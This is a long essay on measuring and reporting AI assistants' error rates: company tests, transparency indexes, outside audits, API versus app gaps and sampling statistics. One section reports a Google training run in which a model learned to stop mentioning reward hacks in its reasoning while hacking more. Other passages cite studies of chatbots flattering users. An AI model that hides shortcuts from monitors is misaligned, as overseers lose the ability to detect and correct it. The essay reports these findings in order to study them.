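By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting a different test. In *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with "state-of-the-art performance" in factuality and other areas. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* that the evaluation uses real conversations in which users had flagged an error, with identifying details removed. GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor.

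When a company reports that it has cut its assistant's errors by half, readers can't tell how many errors remain unless it also gives the error rate. If the company tested only flagged conversations, users couldn't work out even from that rate how often to expect a wrong answer, because the test leaves out all the conversations that went well. It also leaves out the errors nobody noticed, which may well do the most harm.

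The selection can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get 2% of questions wrong, but not the same ones. If the test consists only of questions that the older model got wrong, the older model fails all of them and the newer one nearly none, although users would see no difference in accuracy. The size of this effect in OpenAI's result depends on which models gave the flagged answers and whether OpenAI ran the older model again or counted its original mistakes. Hard cases are still useful because they show developers where a model fails, and a test on ordinary traffic may contain few of them.

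OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, on conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, says that OpenAI built the tests around cases its models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The claim in OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra that the model is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" also rests on difficult requests, some from users and some from people paid to attack the model. Such tests can support a claim that one model is safer than another on difficult requests, but not a claim about how safe either is in ordinary use.

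### The process claim next to the number

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page of test results, opens by saying that OpenAI evaluates each model's safety and performance and will "share these results publicly". When it announced the hub, OpenAI made the more modest claim that it was sharing "a subset" of its safety results, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*.

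The process claim is almost certainly true, because anyone can read the published results. But it would be just as true if the results were poor or if OpenAI had left out the worst ones. The 4.8% figure is riskier for OpenAI, because a large enough outside test could cast doubt on it. Google's process claim is even vaguer. In *Advancing AI safely and responsibly*, Google writes that it rigorously tests its models "at every layer of the stack", without giving a result.

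OpenAI is more cautious in its legal terms than in its announcements. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, quotes OpenAI in its *Provision record* telling users not to "rely on the factual accuracy of output from our models", and has found similar clauses on 292 platforms. Such a clause protects a company whether its error rate is 1% or 30%, so it isn't evidence that the product is bad, but it does mean that the figures in a system card are not guarantees.

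Companies also make mistakes in their own tests. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. It recorded the correction in the card's change log (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI deserves credit for this disclosure, but a reader without its test settings could not have found the error.

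### Two indexes of disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project that began at Stanford University, scores AI companies out of 100, with one point for each item of information they disclose. The items cover how the company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic got 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Microsoft was not among the 13.

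The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens after release, meaning who uses the model and with what effects. An error rate for actual users would belong in the last group. Scores have fallen since 2024 partly because the researchers replaced many of the index's items with harder ones and scored some companies for the first time. But Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, which seems too large a fall for these changes alone to explain. The index also measures only whether a company has disclosed something, so a false figure could earn the same point as a true one.

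The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies' conduct as well as their disclosure. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered public documents and questionnaire answers on 37 indicators. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The summer edition leaves out Microsoft and Amazon.

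The panel found that several companies had published fuller safety frameworks, which are policies for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train further or release. These frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". The institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits and recommends that Google DeepMind and Meta set them up too. A commitment to audits doesn't show what outside reviewers have actually done at these companies. The panel also concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match how those companies behave commercially and on legislation.

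These grades are the opinions of experts, who could weight the indicators as they liked. A few indicators are odd measures of safety, since a company gains by answering the institute's own questionnaire and by endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. None of the 37 indicators measures how often ordinary users get a wrong answer. The index is useful for seeing which policies a company lacks, but Google DeepMind's C is little help in deciding whether to trust an answer from Gemini.

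### How a number can improve when conduct doesn't

When a company trains a model to do well on a measure, the measure may stop tracking what it was meant to measure. Google published an unusually clear example in October 2026 with its newest model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite this risk as a reason Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

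During training, a model earns a score for completing tasks, and it sometimes finds a shortcut that lets it earn the score without doing the work. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain checks may write one that recognizes the checks and prints the expected answers. Developers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can check that reasoning for signs of a shortcut. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well.

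Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's full report showing that the model learned to stop mentioning shortcuts but kept taking them. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone monitoring the model by searching for those terms would have seen a great improvement. Over the same period, features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

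Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise applies to all its shortcuts. It would have admitted 89 of the 100 at the start and about 80 of the 126 at the end. A company that reported only admitted shortcuts could announce a 10% fall while the true number rose by 26%.

This run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages don't describe Gemini as people use it. The explanation is still fairly convincing, because in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

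The same thing could happen to an assistant's error figures without anybody intending it. If a company trains its assistant to reduce the number of answers that users flag, flags may fall because the assistant has become more accurate or because it has become better at sounding right. To find out which, someone has to check answers that nobody flagged, just as Google had to look at the solutions themselves instead of the model's account of them.

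### The reasons for withholding detail

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything, and privacy is the strongest. OpenAI's best test material is its users' conversations, and removing names does not make them safe to release. In 2006 AOL published the search histories of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and within days New York Times reporters had identified one user from her searches. OpenAI is right not to put the flagged conversations online, but it could publish the number of conversations, the months and languages they came from, and the rule for choosing them without identifying anyone. It has already published error rates from private conversations, and adding a sample size would not have exposed anyone either.

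A second reason is competition. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing the competitive landscape as well as safety. A rival could learn something from those details. It is much harder to see what a rival could copy from an error rate or the definition of a major error, though it could use them in its sales pitches. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and has less to lose than OpenAI if a competitor imitates its models.

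Companies also worry that publishing test questions would make scores misleading, since public questions tend to end up in training data and a model can then score well by having seen the answers. Published examples of successful attacks on a safety filter would also help other attackers. These are good reasons to keep current questions secret, but weaker reasons to withhold questions a company no longer uses, and they don't apply to the number of questions, the grading rules or the margin of error. Secrecy also makes it easier for a company to drop the questions its model fails without readers of the system card noticing.

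## Tests run from outside on the public product

Outsiders who can't see a company's test questions can write their own and put them to the assistant. They then grade the answers against a written standard and publish enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. The choices they make, from which questions to ask to how to grade the answers, have a large effect on the result.

In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies disinformation, tested what six AI models tell US voters. It asked 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions for each state were the kind an ordinary voter might ask about registration or postal voting (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). The other five contained false or disputed claims, to test whether the models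 would accept them. The researchers first used official sources to write a full answer to every ordinary question. A language model compared each response with this answer key and flagged possible faults. Seven analysts then graded the response as complete and accurate, incomplete, outdated or wrong.

Of the answers to ordinary questions in English, 29% were incomplete, outdated or wrong. About 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong, including two in which Meta's model gave the wrong date for Election Day. A critic could therefore quote 29% and a company 6% from the same test. De la Fuente and colleagues say that the outdated and wrong answers, 12% of the total, could seriously mislead a voter. That figure may be too low, because by their definition an incomplete answer can omit a step that voters must take for officials to accept their ballots.

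OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers complete and accurate, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. Across all six models, the rate was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. ISD chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so these rates are probably lower than a national average would be.

Other election tests in 2026 produced very different numbers. The company Forum AI tested four chatbots and found a factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of the answers failed. The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) report that the chatbots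 failed to give the address's congressional district 48% of the time. Averaging these figures would make no sense because the tests used different tasks and definitions of failure.

### News answers graded by journalists

One of the largest outside tests so far was about news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organized it with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. They used 30 questions based on what people had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" In May and June 2025, staff put these to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. They checked each answer's accuracy, sources and context, and whether it separated opinion from fact. For accuracy, a "significant" issue meant an error that could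 materially mislead the reader.

The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue of some kind. Gemini looked far worse than the other assistants, at 76%, but the counts in the study's appendix give a different ranking for factual accuracy alone.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant factual inaccuracy | Significant problem with sources |
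|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 72% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 15% |

Gemini had the fewest answers with serious factual errors but came last overall because its answers so often gave no source or cited one that didn't support the claim. Sourcing matters a great deal to a broadcaster whose name appears beside a false statement, and to a reader who wants to check an answer. A reader who only wants to know how many people died in an earthquake would care more about the middle column.

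The set-up also differed from ordinary use in two ways. Each question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few users would think to add. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had access to better material than they usually do. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. However, they published their method in enough detail for others to judge it.

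The BBC had run a similar test on its own a few months earlier. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the larger study. By the time the larger study came out in October, OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT.

### Legal research tools and Google's summaries

An outside test is most useful when a company has made a definite claim. LexisNexis advertised its legal research assistant, Lexis+ AI, as providing "hallucination-free linked legal citations". In 2024 Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and its competitors, and published the results as *Hallucination-Free?* Some questions contained a false premise, such as why a judge had dissented in a case where she had joined the majority. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got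 the law or the facts wrong, or cited a source that did not support its claims.

By that standard, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research in 33%, and GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, in 43%.

LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that the links in its linked citations lead to real documents. The Stanford results don't refute that narrow claim, because an assistant can cite a real case and misdescribe it, but they do refute what many lawyers would have taken the advertisement to mean.

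Thomson Reuters at first did not give the Stanford researchers access to its Westlaw tool, so they tested another of its products. The company objected that they had tested the wrong one, then gave them access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as the first product. The researchers rated only 42% of the Westlaw tool's answers as accurate. Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests, based on how customers use the tool, showed accuracy of about 90%. Customers may well ask easier questions than the researchers did, but nobody outside the company can check the 90% figure.

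In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a newer comparison. ChatGPT and three smaller legal products scored between 74% and 78%, while a group of lawyers scored 69%. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, are harder to test because they don't always appear. The EBU and BBC considered testing them but found that most of their news questions didn't trigger one. In April 2026 the New York Times published a test by the AI company Oumi, which ran the questions from SimpleQA through Google Search. Oumi judged 91% of the answers correct, up from 85% a few months earlier. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. The first objection is fair, and Google's researchers made a corrected set, SimpleQA Verified, because of those errors. But the second objection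 applies equally to the SimpleQA Verified score that Google published in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro.

In a 2025 study of about 1,500 real searches on pregnancy and baby care, Hu, Baumann and colleagues tested Google's AI Overviews without an answer key. They compared each overview with the "featured snippet", an extract from a website that Google often shows on the same page. The two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. When they directly contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but the comparison can't show which.

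### The dispute over Claude and the developer interface

Most people use an assistant through an app or website. Software developers use an application programming interface (API), a paid channel through which their programs send questions to a model and get answers back. Testers like the API because a short program can send thousands of questions overnight. But the company may add instructions, filters and search tools to its app that are not in the API, so the app and the API can give different answers.

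Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. The testers copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Gardner reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the rates varied widely by product. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

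NPR reported on the findings in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

ISD's voting test also found Claude well behind ChatGPT, with 64% of Claude's English answers complete and accurate. But this result can't settle the argument, because ISD tested every model except Meta's through the API, and its researchers warn that the answers may lack safeguards found in the consumer products. If the API makes Claude look worse than it is, both tests would have the same flaw.

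Anthropic's objection was reasonable in principle. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface. On some sets of questions, the gap was large. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher through the API on one test of common-sense reasoning, and Claude Haiku 4.5's two scores differed by 28 points on a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story.

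On average, however, the API scored 3.4 points higher than the website, and all three versions of Claude did better through the API. These results count against Anthropic's explanation but don't rule it out. None of the nine question sets was about voting, so the tests would have missed a safeguard that only affects election questions, and the researchers had turned off web search where they could.

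The gap between API and website results can also change direction from one model to the next. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations with two ChatGPT models, using a third model to play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. GPT-4o flattered the user, encouraged the delusions or otherwise behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API as on the website. GPT-5 behaved worse on the website, but the difference was smaller.

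### What a test would have to do to settle it

To test whether the API caused Claude's errors, researchers would have to ask Claude the same voting questions through the API and the public product at the same time, with the same model version and the same web search setting. Wang and colleagues used a method that would work. They opened a new chat for each question, turned off memory and other personal settings, waited until all the sessions were ready, and then sent the question through every channel within seconds. They asked each question five times and graded all the answers by the same procedure.

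Repetition is essential because an assistant's answers vary even within one channel. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 the same 50 health questions through the ChatGPT website and through the API, three times each. For a typical question, an answer from the website and one from the API had 11% of their cited web pages in common, while two answers from the same channel shared 17% or 18%. The channel therefore made a difference, but most of the variation would have occurred without it. The medical content varied much less, and the channel had only a small effect on it.

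Suppose a tester followed this procedure with 300 voting questions and Claude was wrong on 33% through the API and 31% on the website. Anthropic's explanation would then be wrong, or would account for little of the error. If the website error rate were 10%, Anthropic would be right about the app, but the errors would still matter to anyone using an election service built on the API. The nonprofit described its results as "comparable", but readers can't use that to test Anthropic's explanation without the two error rates, the dates, and the number of questions it repeated on the website.

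Making the API behave like the app would be much cheaper. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding publicly circulated versions of the system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company places before the user's question. The answers became about as variable as those on the website, but the average size of the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. This average is larger than the 3.4 points above because it ignores which channel did better, and it covers only five of the seven models. Changing how randomly the model picks its words had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing how long it reasons made a difference in only one of the combinations they tried.

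For now, anyone making a claim about the app has to test the app itself, which is slow. Even a careful comparison assumes that the company uses the same model in the app and the API, which a tester can't confirm by asking questions. Pu and colleagues want regulators to make companies offer researchers an API that reproduces the consumer product. This seems the best solution, since the company already has the settings that researchers can only guess at.

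### Why test results don't transfer neatly to users

Even a test on the right product may use questions unlike the ones users ask. The EBU and the election nonprofit took theirs from real searches, which is better than inventing them, but people write differently to a chatbot than to a search engine. They add details about themselves, ask follow-up questions and argue. They may also have months of earlier chats that affect the answer, whereas testers usually start with a blank account. Outside testers can measure the error rate on their own questions but not across everything users ask, because only the company has those records.

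Results also go out of date, sometimes without any announcement. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model, under the same name, two months apart and found that its behavior had reversed. If nobody recorded ChatGPT's answer to a question last month, it is too late to get it now. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, therefore argue for systems that ask the same questions every week for years. Their own project, AI Watchman, does this for hundreds of topics. In September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion pills, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer prompts about abortion. A week later, refusals were back to normal. They note that this doesn't prove OpenAI changed anything on purpose. Someone who tested only once would have either missed the rise or taken it for normal behavior.

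Outside tests also depend on reliable grading. When Wang and colleagues checked their automatic grading by hand, on mostly multiple-choice questions, people agreed with it 98.7% of the time. Judging whether a chatbot has flattered someone or encouraged a delusion is harder. The two research assistants who graded the conversations for Kirgis and colleagues agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The study's main results were the same whichever of them did the grading, but this kind of disagreement means a company can often find individual grades to dispute. Testers should therefore publish the answers and grades so that others can check the disputed ones.

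### Permission to test

Companies can also stop outsiders from testing. They can close a tester's account, and their terms of service may prohibit automated use of a chatbot's website, which a large test of the app requires. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid burdening the companies, and warn that researchers who repeat their work may face legal obstacles.

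Outside researchers can lose access quickly, as they have on social media. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reports that in February 2023 X ended free use of its API and began charging up to $5,000 a month. This ended many research projects, including Botometer, which estimated whether an account was automated. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow what was spreading on Facebook.

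In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for people who test AI systems in good faith, and hundreds of researchers signed an open letter supporting the idea. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, sets out a version that would protect testers from lawsuits over legitimate testing and bar companies from suspending their accounts for it. To qualify, testers would have to follow published rules and, in a dispute, show that they had done so. These conditions address companies' legitimate worries that a competitor copying a model's answers or a criminal looking for weaknesses could also claim to be doing research.

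In January 2026 this was still a proposal, and existing US protections are patchy. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but a test of whether Claude knows the voting deadline in Ohio may not count as security research. In 2020 a federal court held that merely breaking a website's terms of service to study discrimination was not a crime under the main US computer-crime law. Neither the policy nor the ruling prevents a company from suing a researcher for breach of contract or closing their account. In October 2024 US copyright officials declined to create an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems.

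The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large services, which now include ChatGPT. That data could one day give researchers better evidence than test questions do, but social media companies have been slow to comply. Burnat and Davidson found that X announced an API for researchers in January 2024 but had given no details of it by the end of the year.

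AI companies can protect outside testers without waiting for a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that they could publicly permit testing and promise in a contract not to retaliate, as many technology companies already do for people who report security flaws. If a company says its assistant is accurate but won't let outsiders check on a large scale, readers can reasonably give the claim less weight.

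### From a failed test to the company's claim

An outside test can refute a claim of a low error rate if the claim is specific enough. Suppose a company said that fewer than 1% of its assistant's answers about voting rules were wrong, and a fair test on the consumer app found errors in 14% of several hundred answers. Chance could not explain the difference, so the company would have to argue that the questions were unusual or the grading was wrong. If the questions and answers were published, outsiders could judge that argument. No such test can refute Amazon's claim of a "high accuracy bar", because Amazon never said how high the bar is.

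A good test result supports a company's claim less strongly than a bad one counts against it. An assistant that answers 300 common questions correctly may still fail on rarer ones, as Alexa did when people began asking for reasons to vote for Harris.

As with Alexa, neither a good nor a bad test result can show whether the company audits its answers. Retesting can reveal a little more. Within a day of a complaint, Alexa stopped giving the false answers that Full Fact had found, which was good evidence that Amazon acts on complaints from fact checkers. Weekly monitoring might also show errors disappearing before anyone had reported them. That would suggest that someone at the company was checking the answers, but a new model, or a correction on a website that the assistant reads, would produce the same pattern.

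## How many answers must be checked

To learn how often an assistant is wrong in ordinary use, someone has to check a sample of the answers it gave to ordinary users, since there are too many to check them all. A few hundred answers can be enough to support a claim that fewer than 1% are wrong, but that is far too few to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 are.

The sampling frame is the full list from which the checker draws, such as every answer ChatGPT gave in October. To take a random sample, the checker selects items from that list by chance alone. In the simplest version, a computer numbers the answers and picks numbers at random, so each answer is equally likely to be picked. Common questions then appear in the sample about as often as they do in real use, and the checker doesn't need to know in advance which questions are common.

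Two random samples from the same list will usually contain slightly different shares of errors. Statisticians allow for this with a confidence interval, a range calculated from the sample. If many checkers each drew a random sample and calculated a 95% confidence interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true error rate. The interval accounts only for chance differences between samples, so if the list is incomplete or the grading is poor, the true rate can be far outside it.

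### The list that only the company has

For an AI assistant, the list to sample from is the company's log of conversations. Outside testers don't have this log, but the company can sample it, much as Facebook samples views to estimate how common hate speech is. OpenAI graded a random sample of live responses to measure how often GPT-5 flattered users or agreed with them too readily. It reported that this behavior was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paid users, but it didn't give the rates themselves or the sample size.

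An auditor with access to the log must still check that it is complete, for example by comparing the number of answers in it with billing and traffic records. The auditor should also pick the random numbers only after the company has handed over the list, so that nobody can alter the chosen answers first. The European Commission's rules for audits under the DSA, published on EUR-Lex, require auditors to choose their samples "without interference by the audited provider". The sample must be representative, and the audit report must justify the sample's size and how it was drawn.

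### A sample with no errors

Suppose a checker draws *n* random answers and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that one random answer is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

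(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero. Drug regulators require it for side effects that nobody in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule also applies to subgroups. If none of 3,000 patients had a side effect, the upper limit on its rate is 0.1%, but for the 300 who were over 75 the limit is 1%.

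The same calculation gives the number of clean answers a company would need to support a claim.

| Claimed error rate | Random answers needed, all correct | Work at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| Under 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
| Under 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 25,000 hours |

Even a product that meets the claim will often fail this test. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the claimed maximum, has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without a mistake. A checker can allow for some bad luck by checking more answers, since finding at most one error in 473 answers also supports a claim of under 1%. But the checker must choose the rule beforehand, because adding answers until the result looks good makes a false claim more likely to pass.

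Auditors of social media platforms often use much smaller samples. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 of the first risk assessments and audit reports under the DSA. EY typically tested 25 items when there were more than 250. If all 25 pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%. When EY found a failure, it tested at least 15 more items, and one failure in 40 gives almost the same upper limit. Deloitte's audit of the online fashion shop Zalando describes a test of 16 notices. Even if all 16 passed, the upper limit would be 17%.

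Samples like these are reasonable for checking whether an automatic step, such as sending a confirmation, works at all, and auditors combine them with other evidence. But the samples can't support a claim that a company makes the wrong decision less than 1% of the time.

### Measuring a rate

A checker who expects to find errors will want an estimate of the rate and a margin around it. For a 95% interval, the usual approximation is

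n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

To measure an error rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, the checker needs 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005², or about 3,000 answers, of which about 60 will be wrong. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. The size of the log hardly matters, so 3,000 answers are enough whether a service gives a million answers a month or a billion.

Companies sometimes give a margin of error without enough detail to interpret it. Sekwenz and colleagues praise Snapchat for taking daily random samples with a stated margin of 5%, and criticize YouTube for calling its samples "statistically significant" without giving their size. If Snapchat's margin means five percentage points, a sample of about 385 items would achieve it, but that margin would be far too wide for measuring a violation rate near 1%. Combining a month of daily samples would give a much narrower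 margin.

An overall error rate can also hide a group of users who get much worse answers. Suppose 90% of an assistant's answers are in English and 1% of those are wrong, while 11% of its answers in other languages are wrong. The overall error rate is 2%. A simple random sample of 3,000 answers would include only about 300 in all other languages combined, and perhaps none in Maltese.

The remedy is a stratified sample, in which the checker divides the log into groups, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group by its share of real use to get the overall rate. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend separate samples for each EU country and language, and for important periods such as the weeks before an election. They also warn that too many groups leave too few items in each. Measuring a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point in each of the 24 official EU languages would take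 about 72,000 answers, and doing so for ten topics in each language would take 720,000. With 300 answers per language, the total is a manageable 7,200 and the margin for each language is about 1.6 points, which is enough to notice a language with an 11% error rate.

Asking the same question repeatedly is not a substitute for asking more questions. If a tester asks 300 questions ten times each, and the assistant is either always right or always wrong on each one, the 3,000 answers contain no more information than 300. The margin is then 1.6 points, instead of the 0.5 that 3,000 different questions would give. In practice, repeating questions adds some information, but less than asking new ones. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, describes two sets of puzzles on which language models averaged about 83%. When questions were repeated, the models' results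 were fairly consistent on one set and varied more on the other.

NIST also distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed list of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second estimate has a wider margin of error, because a different list would have given a somewhat different result. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for the list but not for similar questions in general. Neither figure describes accuracy in real use unless the questions are a random sample of what users ask.

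### When the grader makes mistakes

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so companies and researchers often use a language model as the grader. Two measures of the grader's accuracy are sensitivity, the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong, and specificity, the share of correct answers it marks as correct.

A grader's error count mixes real errors with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

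Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, and marks 5% of answers as wrong. The true error rate is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 2.3%. In a sample of 10,000, about 230 answers are wrong, and the grader catches 207 of them. It also marks 293 of the 9,770 correct answers as wrong, so more than half of the 500 answers it marks as wrong are correct.

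*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which comes from a 1978 method for medical tests. (The paper defines sensitivity and specificity the other way round, with a correct answer as the thing to detect.) To estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some of the answers it graded, known as a calibration set. Lee and colleagues tried the method on a public contest in which people vote for the better of two AI answers. The AI grader's raw verdicts gave biased results for all six models, and the correction removed nearly all of the bias. But the corrected results had 95% intervals 18 to 27 points wide.

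When errors are rare, the correction depends heavily on the specificity. In the example above, a specificity of 0.96 instead of 0.97 would cut the estimated true rate from 2.3% to 1.2%, and 0.95 would cut it to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction with GPT-5.4, which judged whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97, close to the example. However, the specificity was estimated from 94 pairs, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.91 to 0.99. With an observed error rate of 5%, that range would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 4.5%.

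People would have to label about 4,500 correct answers to estimate a specificity of 0.97 to within half a percentage point. They could measure a 2% error rate directly, with the same precision, by checking 3,000 answers, so this method may save no work when errors are rare.

A better way to use the grader is to have people recheck all 500 answers it marked as wrong, plus a random 1,000 of the 9,500 it passed. These 1,500 checks would give the true rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 0.75 from checking 1,500 random answers without a grader.

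A company also can't assume that a grader is equally accurate on every model's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI graders mark biology questions answered by two smaller models. The correction formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. For one grader, this number was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Fiedler also found a case in which applying one model's calibration to both led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the worse model was better. Anyone comparing a new assistant with an old one should therefore have people label answers from both.

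### How far graders agree

AI graders do best when they have an answer key and the answers are short. For *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people and a Gemini model graded 400 short answers against reference answers. Their agreement had a kappa of at least 0.93, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which can make plain percentages misleading when most answers are correct. In *ListQA* (2026), an AI grader and people gave the same verdict on 92.8% of 3,313 items in factual lists, with a kappa of 0.79.

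Longer, more open-ended answers are much harder to grade. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. They agreed little beyond chance on correctness (kappa 0.14), and GPT-5.4 was more lenient, averaging 1.44 out of 2 against the raters' 1.24. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports the opposite bias in legal answers. The AI grader agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, but nearly all the disagreements were over correct answers that it marked wrong. Its grades would have put the error rate at 38%, while people found 28%.

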